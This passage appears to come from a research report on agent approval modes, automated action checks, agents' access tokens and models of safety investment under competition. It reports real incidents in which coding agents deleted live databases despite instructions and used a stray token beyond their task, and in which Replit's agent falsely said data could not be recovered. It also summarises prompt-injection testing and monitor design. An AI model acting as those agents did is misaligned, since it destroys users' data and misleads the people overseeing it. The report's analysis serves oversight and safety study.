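- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. In a sample of 998,481 calls, that is about 8,000 actions.

The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But they also leave out any later checks by the company, which Anthropic cannot see. The sample counts tool calls instead of products, so an agent that edits a file 50 times counts 50 times as much as one that sends a single email. Software engineering made up nearly half of all calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent. So even if Anthropic's classifications are right, the averages are a poor guide to how much supervision a typical sales or support agent gets.

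### Tired reviewers and automated checks

The strongest evidence for removing permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which wanted to remove them and published its August figures to justify the new default. Claude Code users approved 97% of prompts in those figures, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

The agents' reliability could explain much of that rate, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before it started work, which suggests they paid more attention to plans than to individual commands. The comparison is imperfect because people also reject safe plans that aren't what they want.

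Users had also found ways around the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all prompts turned off. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using the terminal version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed any command beginning with "python", a general-purpose programming language.

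Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to see whether people would notice a dangerous command. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

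Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It caught 800 that testers approved and missed only six that testers rejected, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have stopped 943, hardly more than auto mode alone. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

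The testers had less reason to be careful than real users, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would have no consequences for them. A programmer connected to a company's live database might do much better. The experiment is still good evidence that repeated prompts wear people down, because the testers' performance fell within sessions where the stakes stayed the same.

Auto mode did somewhat worse in an earlier test on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had tried to do something its user hadn't authorised, and the check missed 17% of them. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that for someone who already reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

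Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. If auto mode sessions were three times as likely to be flagged, for example, serious harm would be slightly more common among them overall. Users also chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

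Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review. This productivity figure has a similar weakness, because adopters may already have been more productive than other users, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful software.

### When fewer prompts are safer

If the testers' results held in practice, an automated check would let through 11 of every 100 dangerous commands, while a person would let through 86. An agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under the check to do as much harm as under manual approval. Even if adopters' agents attempted 25% more commands of every kind, the check would still be far safer.

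A careful reviewer gets a different result. The second row below assumes someone who rejects 95% of dangerous commands:

| Dangerous commands that run, out of 100 | Person approves | Automated check | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer like the testers | 86 | 11 | 100 |
| Careful reviewer (hypothetical) | 5 | 11 | 100 |

If a firm removes prompts without adding another check, inattentive users are only slightly worse off, because they were already approving nearly everything. But 20 times as many dangerous commands run for the careful user. A vendor therefore can't judge from the average approval rate whether its prompts are useless, since a few careful customers may be getting most of the benefit.

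Claude Code usually lets the agent read information and edit files inside the project without review. Other actions go to a fast filter that errs towards blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower review. When Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's use of the tool, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the second review cut that to 0.4%. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

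Codex relies more on its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Instead, a reviewing model approved 713 of them and rejected seven. After four of the rejections the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

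A small firm that copies only the agent's habit of seldom asking for approval will not get the same results. It could build a check on the agent's actions without training a model. Cursor's check runs on small models rented from Google and Anthropic, and OpenAI has published the code for Auto-review. But the firm would still have to decide which actions are harmful in its own product. An accounting agent might need to distinguish a normal payment from one the customer never intended, and rules written for programmers would be little help with that.

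A firm would also need examples to test the check on. Gomes and McPeak reduced about 12 hours of Cursor employees' sessions to 6,122 labelled actions. They added invented cases for rare dangers, such as an agent changing live customer data, and repeated tests to find cases where the check gave inconsistent answers. A firm with few customers would have less ordinary activity to learn from and might not see a serious failure until after launch.

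Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at recognising both danger and what the user intended, so a firm that saves money by using a weaker model for checking may get a weaker check. Anthropic has stopped charging most Claude Code users for the extra text its check processes, and Cursor doesn't charge separately for its own check. A startup with a 25% gross margin would find it harder to absorb the cost of running one.

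Fixed rules cost less to run. Seqera, which makes software for scientific data analysis, lets users choose a "full" mode that runs everything except commands in a dangerous category, according to its *Command approval*. These rules are predictable but can't take account of what the user asked for. Gomes and McPeak give the example of a command that runs a script, which may be safe or unsafe depending on its contents.

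Even the vendors with automated checks advise against relying on them completely. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* tells users to treat the feature as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Similarly, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent asks for approval by default.

### How much competition explains

Some users asked Google to catch up with its competitors. In February 2026, a user of Antigravity, Google's code editor, reported that it kept asking for approval even when set to "Always Proceed". The report, *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect* (2026), listed "Competitive disadvantage vs. Cursor" among the consequences. In *[Feature Request] Zero-Approval "Fast Mode" for Iterative Agent*, another user complained that Antigravity was much slower than VS Code's Autopilot mode and asked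 Google to add a similar mode.

These are only two posts, and the first was about a setting that didn't work. Other requests mention no competitor. *[Feature Request] True YOLO Mode* asks Google to remove every confirmation because the prompts defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. Another request was narrower. In *Windsurf: be able to "whitelist" certain commands*, Sanders wanted the agent to run a test without asking and accepted that it shouldn't control everything. Windsurf met that request with a list of approved commands, then added Turbo mode because, according to Cognition's *Windsurf Wave 3*, running everything was the "most requested version".

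Vendors also compare themselves with named rivals on safety as well as autonomy. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how agents respond to malicious instructions hidden in material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. Most of that difference comes from the models rather than the approval modes, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude with no check at all. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison. Still, Anthropic evidently expected customers to care whether an autonomous agent was safe.

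The record is mixed on whether application-layer firms loosened approval sooner than labs that train their own models. Cursor offered unchecked auto-approval in 2024 and made its checked mode the default about 11 weeks before Anthropic did. But Anthropic and OpenAI released their automated checks before Cursor released its own. The two groups also sell to the same programmers, so a lab may loosen approval because an application-layer firm has done so. The groups are also getting harder to distinguish, since Cursor is now called Grok Build, after another company's models.

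Better models are only part of the explanation. In Anthropic's February study, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was steady across model releases. If ability were the only limit, turn length should have jumped when new models came out. Still, better models probably made it practical to review actions automatically.

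The evidence for prompt fatigue is stronger. Users at both Anthropic and OpenAI evaded approval prompts in the same ways, and the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were moving towards skipping all permission checks. The labs' own staff also use these modes heavily. Auto mode is the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic, and by April 2026 Auto-review accounted for most of the text that OpenAI employees processed with the Codex desktop app. Competition for customers can't explain this internal use, though pressure to do research faster might.

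Fatigue doesn't explain why Cursor pushed people away from approval prompts they had chosen to keep. In June 2026, Paul_Boudreaux complained in *Run mode not respected* that Cursor's approval prompt included a ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". Anyone who approved a command without unticking the box switched to Auto-review for later commands. A Cursor employee called the box "an intentional nudge" and conceded that it wasn't clear enough about consent.

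Another customer wrote in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* that commands had begun running without approval and that one of them had deleted a database. Cursor's staff replied that Auto-review was safer for most people, because they click Run without thinking, and that others could turn off the suggestion. Auto-review may be safer for the average user, but these customers had deliberately chosen tighter control.

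Some settings have become stricter despite competition. In July 2025, Cursor switched from lists of forbidden commands to lists of permitted ones for deciding what could run automatically, according to AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls*. In October 2026, it added an option that makes the agent ask before reading files outside the current project, though by default the agent can still read them freely.

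Competition therefore explains the early, unchecked options better than the later defaults. Vendors released Yolo Mode and Turbo mode more than a year before the automated checks, though they could have made users wait for those checks. By the time Cursor and Anthropic changed their defaults, they had an automated check to replace the approval prompt and good evidence that people had stopped reading the prompt. Competition may still have determined how quickly they acted, but they would have had reason to change the defaults without it.

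## How agents come to hold broad access to customers' systems

A coding agent usually starts with the access its user already has. An agent that answers customers or updates sales records must first gain access to software that other companies run. Automated checks and approval prompts limit which actions an agent takes, but the most damage it could do depends on the access it has.

### From the consent screen to the token

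Suppose a company buys a support agent and wants it to look up orders in a customer database that another firm hosts. Much business software handles this through OAuth, a standard that lets one program act inside another without learning the user's password. The connection takes a few clicks:

1. An administrator presses "Connect" in the agent vendor's product, which opens the database company's own login page.
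2. A consent screen lists the permissions that the vendor wants, called scopes. One scope might cover reading contacts, and another might cover changing any record. Often the administrator can only accept or refuse the whole list.
3. If the administrator accepts, the database company issues an access token, a string of characters that works like a key card. It often adds a refresh token, which the vendor can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire.
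4. The vendor stores the tokens, and its software presents one with every request the agent makes.

When an agent sends a request, the database company checks that the agent's access token is valid and covers the request, but it cannot tell why the agent made it. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the same arrangement at Railway, a company that hosts apps and databases. Railway runs any command sent with a valid token, whether it comes from an AI agent or a script that an engineer wrote years ago.

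Many connections use a stored credential, such as a password or key saved in a file, instead of a consent screen. These credentials often grant full access, with no way to limit it. Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident* that anyone holding the connection string for a database hosted by Prisma can read and change all of it. The customer can't make the string read-only or limit it to certain tables, and creating a new string leaves the old one working. A coding agent that can read the files on a programmer's computer can use any such credential it finds there, even if no one meant it to.

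Railway lets users choose narrower access. An account token gives access to everything the user can reach, a workspace token to one team's projects, and a project token can be limited to one project's test version. Other companies' apps connect through OAuth, with permissions that the user explicitly grants.

Connectors make it quicker to give agents this access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for them. A platform publishes a list of tools with a description of each, and any AI application that follows the standard can call them, so vendors don't have to write separate code for every platform. Railway's MCP server accepts Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and GitHub Copilot, among others. The user logs in through a browser and picks which projects the agent may reach. The access tokens are short-lived and never stored in a file on the user's computer.

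The server offers only predefined tools, which limits what an agent can do through it. But the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, or bypass the server if it finds another key. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in writing that the predefined tools mean an agent can't "go rogue".

### Why vendors ask for more than a task needs

A vendor can avoid failed tasks and later delays by asking for every permission on the first day. If each of an agent's tasks touches five systems, and the agent has a 3% chance of lacking a permission it needs in each one, about 14% of its tasks would fail for that reason alone. At Intercom's price of $0.99 per resolved case, the vendor would lose about $1,400 in revenue on every 10,000 cases. It could ask for the missing permissions later, but an administrator would then have to approve another consent screen, and any new feature that needs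 those permissions would have to wait.

Separating an agent's access to test and live systems also takes engineering work. Replit, whose agent builds and hosts apps for people who describe what they want, originally gave each app a single database for both testing and live use. Thom writes in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that this made changes simpler. After splitting the two, Replit needed software to carry changes in a database's structure from the test version to the live one.

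A vendor that supplies more of a customer's systems is also harder to replace. In Sacra's *Owning the Stack Drives Retention*, a product leader at Replit said that when one company supplies the storage, the app builder, the hosting and the logins, "it becomes really hard for a nontechnical person to leave".

Customers sometimes grant wide access partly because they don't know they are doing it. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. He adds that many of Railway's users now arrive through an AI agent and have less experience than the engineers the platform was built for. Even customers who understand what a token permits see the benefit of wide access immediately, while the harm is rare and may fall on someone else.

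The broader an agent's task, the harder it is for a customer to limit the agent's access to what the task requires. In November 2026, Replit launched Missions, in which a group of agents pursues a goal within a budget and limits that the customer sets (Replit, 2026). One suggested goal is to win a company's first ten paying enterprise customers. The agents work out which industries and buyers to approach, so the customer would struggle to list in advance the permissions they will need.

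Competition strengthens these motives when buyers compare products in short trials, because a product that works within minutes will look better than one whose users must keep granting it access. But Thom's and Abdelwahab's explanations are about convenience, which a monopolist would value too.

### Replit's agent and the shared database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin spent nine days using Replit's agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software founders. The agent then deleted the app's live database. Fortune reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

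The agent could change live data because Replit had given the app a single database for both the preview and the live version. SaaStr wrote afterwards that this possibility had never occurred to the team. Replit's design therefore gave the agent this access, and Lemkin accepted it without knowing. He had also told the agent to stop changing things, with 11 warnings in capital letters by SaaStr's count, but the warnings were only text for the model to take into account and did not change the agent's permissions.

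The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, but he restored it with Replit's rollback feature. He mainly lost time and money spent on the platform. CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe* put his extra bill at $607 and reported that Replit had promised a refund.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this "unacceptable". The warnings and the order of events come from Lemkin's account. The Stack noted that he hadn't published his exact prompts, that "production" overstated the status of a hastily built test project, and that Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature. The screenshots in which the agent said it had "panicked" are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain its action will produce a plausible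 explanation whether or not it is true.

Masad responded publicly on 20 July, two days after Lemkin posted about the deletion, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He promised to separate test and live databases automatically. He also announced better rollback, agent access to Replit's documentation, and a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the database separation was soon in public testing.

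The main fix is still in place. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database, though for most apps it can read an up-to-date copy. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags any change that could remove data and waits for approval.

Older apps kept a related weakness for longer. Copying one also copied its database connection, so the original and the copy could both write to the same data. Replit didn't shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after Lemkin's loss. SaaStr also pointed out that a planning mode wouldn't enforce the kind of freeze on changes that Lemkin had been trying to impose.

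### Drift's stolen tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that talks to potential buyers on a company's website. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, bought it in 2024. According to The Record, customers typically connect Drift to their Salesforce records so that it can track these conversations. Each customer approved its own connection, and Drift stored the resulting access tokens.

Between 8 and 18 August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who traced the campaign for Google, judged in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves mainly wanted passwords and keys that customers had left in their records and that could open other systems.

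Estimates of the scale differ. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. Salesforce spoke of "a small number of customers". In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact, but this count isn't directly comparable with Google's, which included possible victims.

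The scope of the tokens determined how much the thieves could take. In Salesforce they searched support cases and user lists as well as sales records, although a sales chatbot arguably has little need for old support cases. They also used Drift tokens to read email in Google Workspace, but reached very few accounts there. Larsen and colleagues explain that the tokens opened only accounts specifically connected to Drift.

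Drift's customers bore most of the immediate burden. They had to treat their data as compromised, search it for exposed passwords and replace every credential they found.

Most of what is known about how the thieves got in comes from Salesloft and from Mandiant, the Google-owned firm it hired to investigate. Salesloft dated the intrusion to March 2025, five months before the thefts. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* listed several things the company hadn't explained, including why the tokens were in the environment the thieves took them from. Salesloft at first said that only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk, which turned out to be false.

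Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and the thefts stopped. Salesforce also removed Drift from AppExchange, its marketplace for other companies' software. On 5 September, Salesloft took Drift offline to rebuild its security.

### PocketOS and a token for web addresses

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database from Railway with a single request. The founder described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane) before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered.

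By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't work. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a Railway token from an unrelated file. The company had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also delete live data. Crane had not known this and wrote that Railway gave no warning.

Railway's Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found on the user's machine an account token with the widest access available, and that Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately. PocketOS had therefore granted the access, through a process that Railway admits was unclear.

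Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything, while Abdelwahab replied that a token with the right scope had been available. They could both be partly correct. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act, for example to one project, but he doesn't mention any that limit what it can do there. A token limited to the test environment would have saved the database, but one for managing the live product's web addresses might still have been able to delete the product's data.

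The first to be affected were PocketOS's customers, the rental companies. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS ran on a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data, which took two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

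Much of the information about Cursor's side of the incident comes only from Crane, including the agent's task and the safety rules it was supposed to follow. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The Daily WTF blamed PocketOS for switching off protections but offered no proof that it had.

Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion. Requests sent by software had no such delay, because the company had designed that option for scripts that engineers wrote and tested beforehand, but agents use it too. Crane also noted that Railway had promoted its MCP server to users of coding agents the day before the deletion, although the agent never used that server.

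Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the command the agent had used. Abdelwahab wrote that the delay now applied to "all deletes", and a reply apparently from Railway in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirmed the change for storage volumes. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's scope clearer.

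The repair may have been narrower than Railway's announcement suggested. On 18 June, a developer accidentally deleted a live project with a typed command. In the thread *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026), a reply from Railway's side said that deletions by command or by software were still immediate and permanent. The April change may have covered storage volumes but not whole projects, or the reply may have been out of date. Either way, eight weeks after the incident, customers were getting different information from the company's support staff and its blog. No agent was involved this time, and the thread closed with no sign that the developer had recovered the data.

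### Agent errors and stolen keys need different safeguards

At Replit and PocketOS, an agent took a harmful action that nobody had asked for. At Drift, people stole the chatbot's stored tokens and used them directly. The chatbot did nothing wrong, and a program without AI would have exposed the same data if it had stored the same tokens. The Drift theft is therefore evidence about permissions, not autonomy.

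The table compares how three safeguards would probably have changed each outcome:

| | Replit | Drift | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A person approves each action** | Prevents the deletion if the person reads the request | No effect, since the thieves didn't go through the chatbot | Prevents the deletion if the person reads the request |
| **Narrower permissions** | Prevents the deletion | Reduces what the thieves can copy | Prevents the deletion if the token excludes live data |
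| **Time to undo a deletion** | Limits the harm, as rollback did | No effect, since nobody can undo copying | Turns days of disruption into a short outage |

Narrower permissions help in all three cases, even when a reviewer is tired or the model doesn't follow its instructions. Competition is therefore most dangerous if it leads firms to widen agents' permissions as well as remove approval prompts.

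Broad access also makes each vendor a more valuable target. Railway itself had data stolen in October 2026. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Incident Report* that an intruder had obtained customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and keys, from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. The company believes the intruder wanted to steal and resell keys to AI models. Although both the intruder and Railway used AI agents during the breach, it was another conventional one, and a customer could have lost its keys even if its own agents had never made a mistake.

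### Whether reputation disciplined the vendors

Public embarrassment produced quick fixes. Replit promised its main fix within two days of Lemkin's post, and Railway changed its software within a week of the deletion. Replit took away the agent's write access to live data and Railway made deletions reversible, so customers could keep delegating as much as before. Neither company made agents ask permission more often as a rule, though cautious users could choose Replit's planning mode to hold the agent back.

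Evidence that customers left is much harder to find. Asplund estimated Replit's annual recurring revenue at about $106 million around the time of the incident (*Replit at $106M ARR*), $300 million at the end of 2025 and $525 million in April 2026 (*Replit passes $500M/year*, 2026). By these estimates, revenue grew almost fivefold in about ten months.

Replit's revenue growth slowed from almost 35% a month in the spring of 2025 to an average of about 19% a month over the rest of the year, if the first estimate is for the end of June. This is weak evidence of lost trust, because growth of 35% a month would multiply revenue 36-fold in a year, which no company could keep up for long. It would be fairer to compare Replit with Lovable, a rival that had $100 million in recurring revenue and was growing at nearly the same rate just before the incident. A gap that opened between the two afterwards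 might reflect damage to Replit's reputation.

The affected customers didn't leave in anger either. Lemkin kept using Replit, according to SFist (2025). Crane had urged other companies to reconsider using Railway, but after the data was restored, Crane wrote of having "always LOVED the service stack" and offered to help improve it. Getting the data back surely helped, and the difficulty of moving to another service may have too. The Replit product leader described that difficulty as a strength of the business.

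For Railway, the evidence is mixed. Its October figures imply that it had about 5.4 million workspaces six months after the PocketOS deletion, though many of these may be small or unused. After the October theft, Prisma published a guide for developers who wanted to move their databases to its own service. *We stopped a Railway migration 3 weeks out* (Cherepanov, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team cancelled a client's move to Railway shortly before the switch, and examines Railway's backups and its ability to reverse changes. This was one team's decision, and nothing links it to PocketOS.

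Drift's reputation suffered most. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, told CyberScoop that Drift's name was "totally tainted" and that Salesloft would probably have to change it. Customers had little chance to punish Drift by leaving, because Salesforce had cut off Drift's most important connection and Salesloft had then switched the product off.

Reputational pressure also applies only to failures that people hear about. Lemkin was posting daily to a large audience. Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion and got a reply. The developer who lost a project in June was told in a forum thread that the data was probably gone. That developer had no backups configured, so the case differs from Crane's in more than publicity. Still, a vendor that responds to public anger will tend to fix what famous customers complain about, while a small firm's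 customers may never learn that others had the same problem.

### When the platform owner closes the door

The owner of a large business platform can stop every customer's connection to an outside product at once by refusing the product's tokens, which scattered customers can't do. It can also use this power to shut out competitors.

Salesforce used this power against Salesloft in 2025. After cancelling Drift's tokens, it disabled every connection between its platform and Salesloft's products, according to Field Effect, a security company. These included the connection to Salesloft's main sales software, which Mandiant later confirmed was technically separate from Drift and hadn't been compromised. Salesforce restored that connection on 7 September but left Drift disconnected.

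Salesforce had good reasons to act broadly. The thieves were copying its customers' data, and they had got in through an outside product's connection. Google agreed that a flaw in the core Salesforce platform had not caused the thefts. Salesloft's early statement about who was at risk had already proved wrong, so Salesforce couldn't safely assume that the rest of Salesloft's products were secure. Waiting for proof would have left customers exposed.

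The wider ban interrupted a Salesloft product that turned out to be sound, and customers who relied on it lost the link to their own records. Salesforce's own Agentforce agents don't need another company's permission to reach Salesforce data. A buyer who saw an outside vendor disconnected overnight might reasonably decide that Salesforce's own agent was safer to buy, even if it was less capable.

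Salesforce seems to have been mainly protecting customers, since it imposed the ban after a real theft and lifted it for the sound product once investigators had cleared that product. Google took a similar but narrower step when it cancelled the Drift Email tokens and suspended the link between Drift and Workspace. A ban imposed without an incident, or kept in place after the vendor had fixed the fault, would look much more like an attempt to exclude a rival.

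A platform can also restrict how outside agents connect without restricting which agents can connect. Railway wants agents to use its MCP server instead of stray tokens, and it lets competing coding tools do so. It also offers its own Railway Agent, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. If Railway gave its own agent useful tools that it withheld from the others, the safety measure would give the company a sales advantage.

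Application-layer firms therefore attract buyers by reaching more systems, but the owners of those systems can cut them off after a serious failure. The risk of being cut off gives a vendor a strong reason to protect its tokens, because losing access to Salesforce could end its business in a day. It does less to prevent an agent's ordinary mistakes. A wrong update made with a valid token looks like any other request, and if it damages only one customer's records, the platform owner may never hear of it.

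## What economic models predict about safety investment under competition

Replit and Railway repaired their products after public failures. Spending on safety before a failure is harder to observe, so economists have studied it with mathematical models. In the simplest model, competition does not change how safe a firm makes its product. *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) describes this textbook case, in which a firm fully compensates everyone it harms and safety costs a constant amount per unit sold. An extra dollar spent on safety then saves the firm exactly what it saves society, whether the firm is a monopolist or has many competitors.

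Neither condition holds well for AI agents. A firm pays once to test an agent or train it to avoid a dangerous action, and the work then covers every task the agent performs. That spending is worth more to a firm with more sales, so the number of competitors matters. Many people harmed by agents also go uncompensated.

### One provider and several competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a provider that rents its model to several rival firms. The example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes causes an accident, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agencies bear the resulting fines or reputational damage, while the provider loses nothing directly. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

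The decisions come in this order, and everyone anticipates the later steps:

1. The provider chooses how much safety data to collect, n.
2. Each firm negotiates its fee with the provider separately.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety data of its own to add, k.
4. The firms choose how much to sell, and demand sets the prices.

The provider's data helps every firm but is less relevant to any one of them. Tsoy therefore counts n points of it as n^ρ points of a firm's own data, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 100 points from the provider do the work of 10 from the firm. The firm's cost for each unit it sells, apart from the access fee, is:

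a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The last part is the cost of accidents that more data could prevent. The firm's best choice of k is:

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Each firm has a target, k_m, for total safety data. If the provider has collected less than k_m, the firm collects the rest, and otherwise it collects nothing.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b | Size of the preventable accident cost per unit sold |
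| β | How fast accidents fall as data grows (if β = 1, doubling the data halves them) |
| λ | Cost to the firm of one more point of safety data |
| A | How much a firm's profit rises for each unit by which its cost per sale falls |
| m | Number of competing firms |
| γ | How easily customers can substitute one firm's product for another's, from 0 (unrelated products) to 1 (identical ones) |
| M | Size of the market |
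| a | Cost per sale with a perfectly trained model, before the provider's running costs |
| w | Provider's cost of running the model for one sale |

Competition affects the target only through A:

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))

q = (1 − a − w) / (2 + γ(m − 1))

Here Mq is approximately what each firm sells, and prices are scaled so that 1 is the most any customer would pay.

### From two firms to ten

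Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.8, so the products are close substitutes. If the number of firms grows from two to ten, each firm's sales fall by 70%, so a safeguard that saves a cent per sale becomes much less valuable. A firm that lowers its costs can also take customers from more rivals, which makes the saving on each sale worth 28% more. The drop in sales has a much larger effect, so k_m falls by about 38%.

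Tsoy compares the firms' target with two others. One maximises the combined profit of the firms and the provider. The other maximises "market welfare", which adds the customers' benefit from the product but leaves out the harm that accidents do to them. The table sets the firms' target in a two-firm market to 100:

| Number of firms | Firms' own target | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
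|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 107 |
| 3 | 92 | 60 | 91 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 | 73 |
| 10 | 62 | 24 | 53 |

In the model, when ten firms compete, each aims for 38% less safety data than it would with two firms, but about 2.6 times as much as it would if all ten coordinated to maximise industry profit. Coordinated firms would aim for less because sales that one firm takes from another don't add to the industry's profit.

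Tsoy concludes that competition generally leads firms to invest more in safety than a coordinated industry would. This doesn't imply that adding competitors makes products safer. For software firms that rent the same models, it is more useful to compare markets with few and many rivals, and each firm's safety target is lower when there are many.

Customers would notice the 38% cut, which raises preventable accident costs by 60% for each unit sold when β equals 1. Ten firms together also sell 52% more than two firms do, so these accidents cost about 2.4 times as much in total. Both cost figures assume that the provider hasn't already exceeded the firms' target.

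Shared models may also make products more alike, which raises γ. With ten firms, raising γ from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts the target by another 11%. The effect reverses when products are nearly identical, because a small cost advantage then wins many customers. But with ten firms this happens only once γ passes 0.9, and the target then recovers by less than 1%.

Daughety and Reinganum found the same pattern in a model unrelated to AI. Adding firms always reduced safety effort, while making products more alike first reduced it and then increased it. Their study only partly counts as independent support because both models use Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to sell and prices adjust.

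Chen and Hua (2017) used a different kind of model, in which firms invest in safety partly to protect their reputations. They too found that a firm gains less from a good reputation when it has more competitors or a less distinctive product, because it earns less from each customer and so has less to lose by disappointing them.

### What the provider adds

The provider in Tsoy's model doesn't pay for accidents, but it still has a reason to prevent them, because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer AI model. One improvement can raise the fee that every firm pays, so the provider invests more in safety as the number of firms grows.

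The next table continues the example with β at 1 and γ at 0.8. It assumes that ρ is 0.5, that data costs the provider and the firms the same, and that the provider uses a subscription fee to capture half of the gains it bargains over. The scale is arbitrary.

| Number of firms | Provider's contribution, n^ρ | Each firm's own data, k | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
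| 20 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 3.7 | 0 | 3.7 |

With two firms, the provider adds nothing to the model's built-in safety, which counts as 1.0. With ten, it contributes 2.5, but products are no safer, because each firm cuts its own data by the same amount. The provider's contribution raises total safety only when it exceeds the firms' target, which takes about 15 firms in this example. After that, extra competitors make products slightly safer.

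The ten firms also waste money by collecting similar data separately. If the provider collected 10.3 more points, the firms could collect 15.7 fewer between them and the total would still be 4.1. But the provider would recover only half of that saving, about 7.8 points, through higher fees, so it doesn't do this. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to collect the extra data, but in the model each negotiates alone.

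Tsoy sketches a market with several providers and finds that competition lowers fees but does not change safety investment, as long as switching is costly enough for providers to earn something.

A firm that uses an open-weight model may lose the benefit of a provider's extra safety data. Tsoy assumes such a model has only its built-in safety. In the 20-firm example, a firm that switched to one would collect more data itself but reach a total of only 3.0, compared with 3.6 on the rented model.

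### When other people bear the harm

The target also depends on b, the accident cost that the firm pays. When β is 1, halving b cuts k_m by about 29%.

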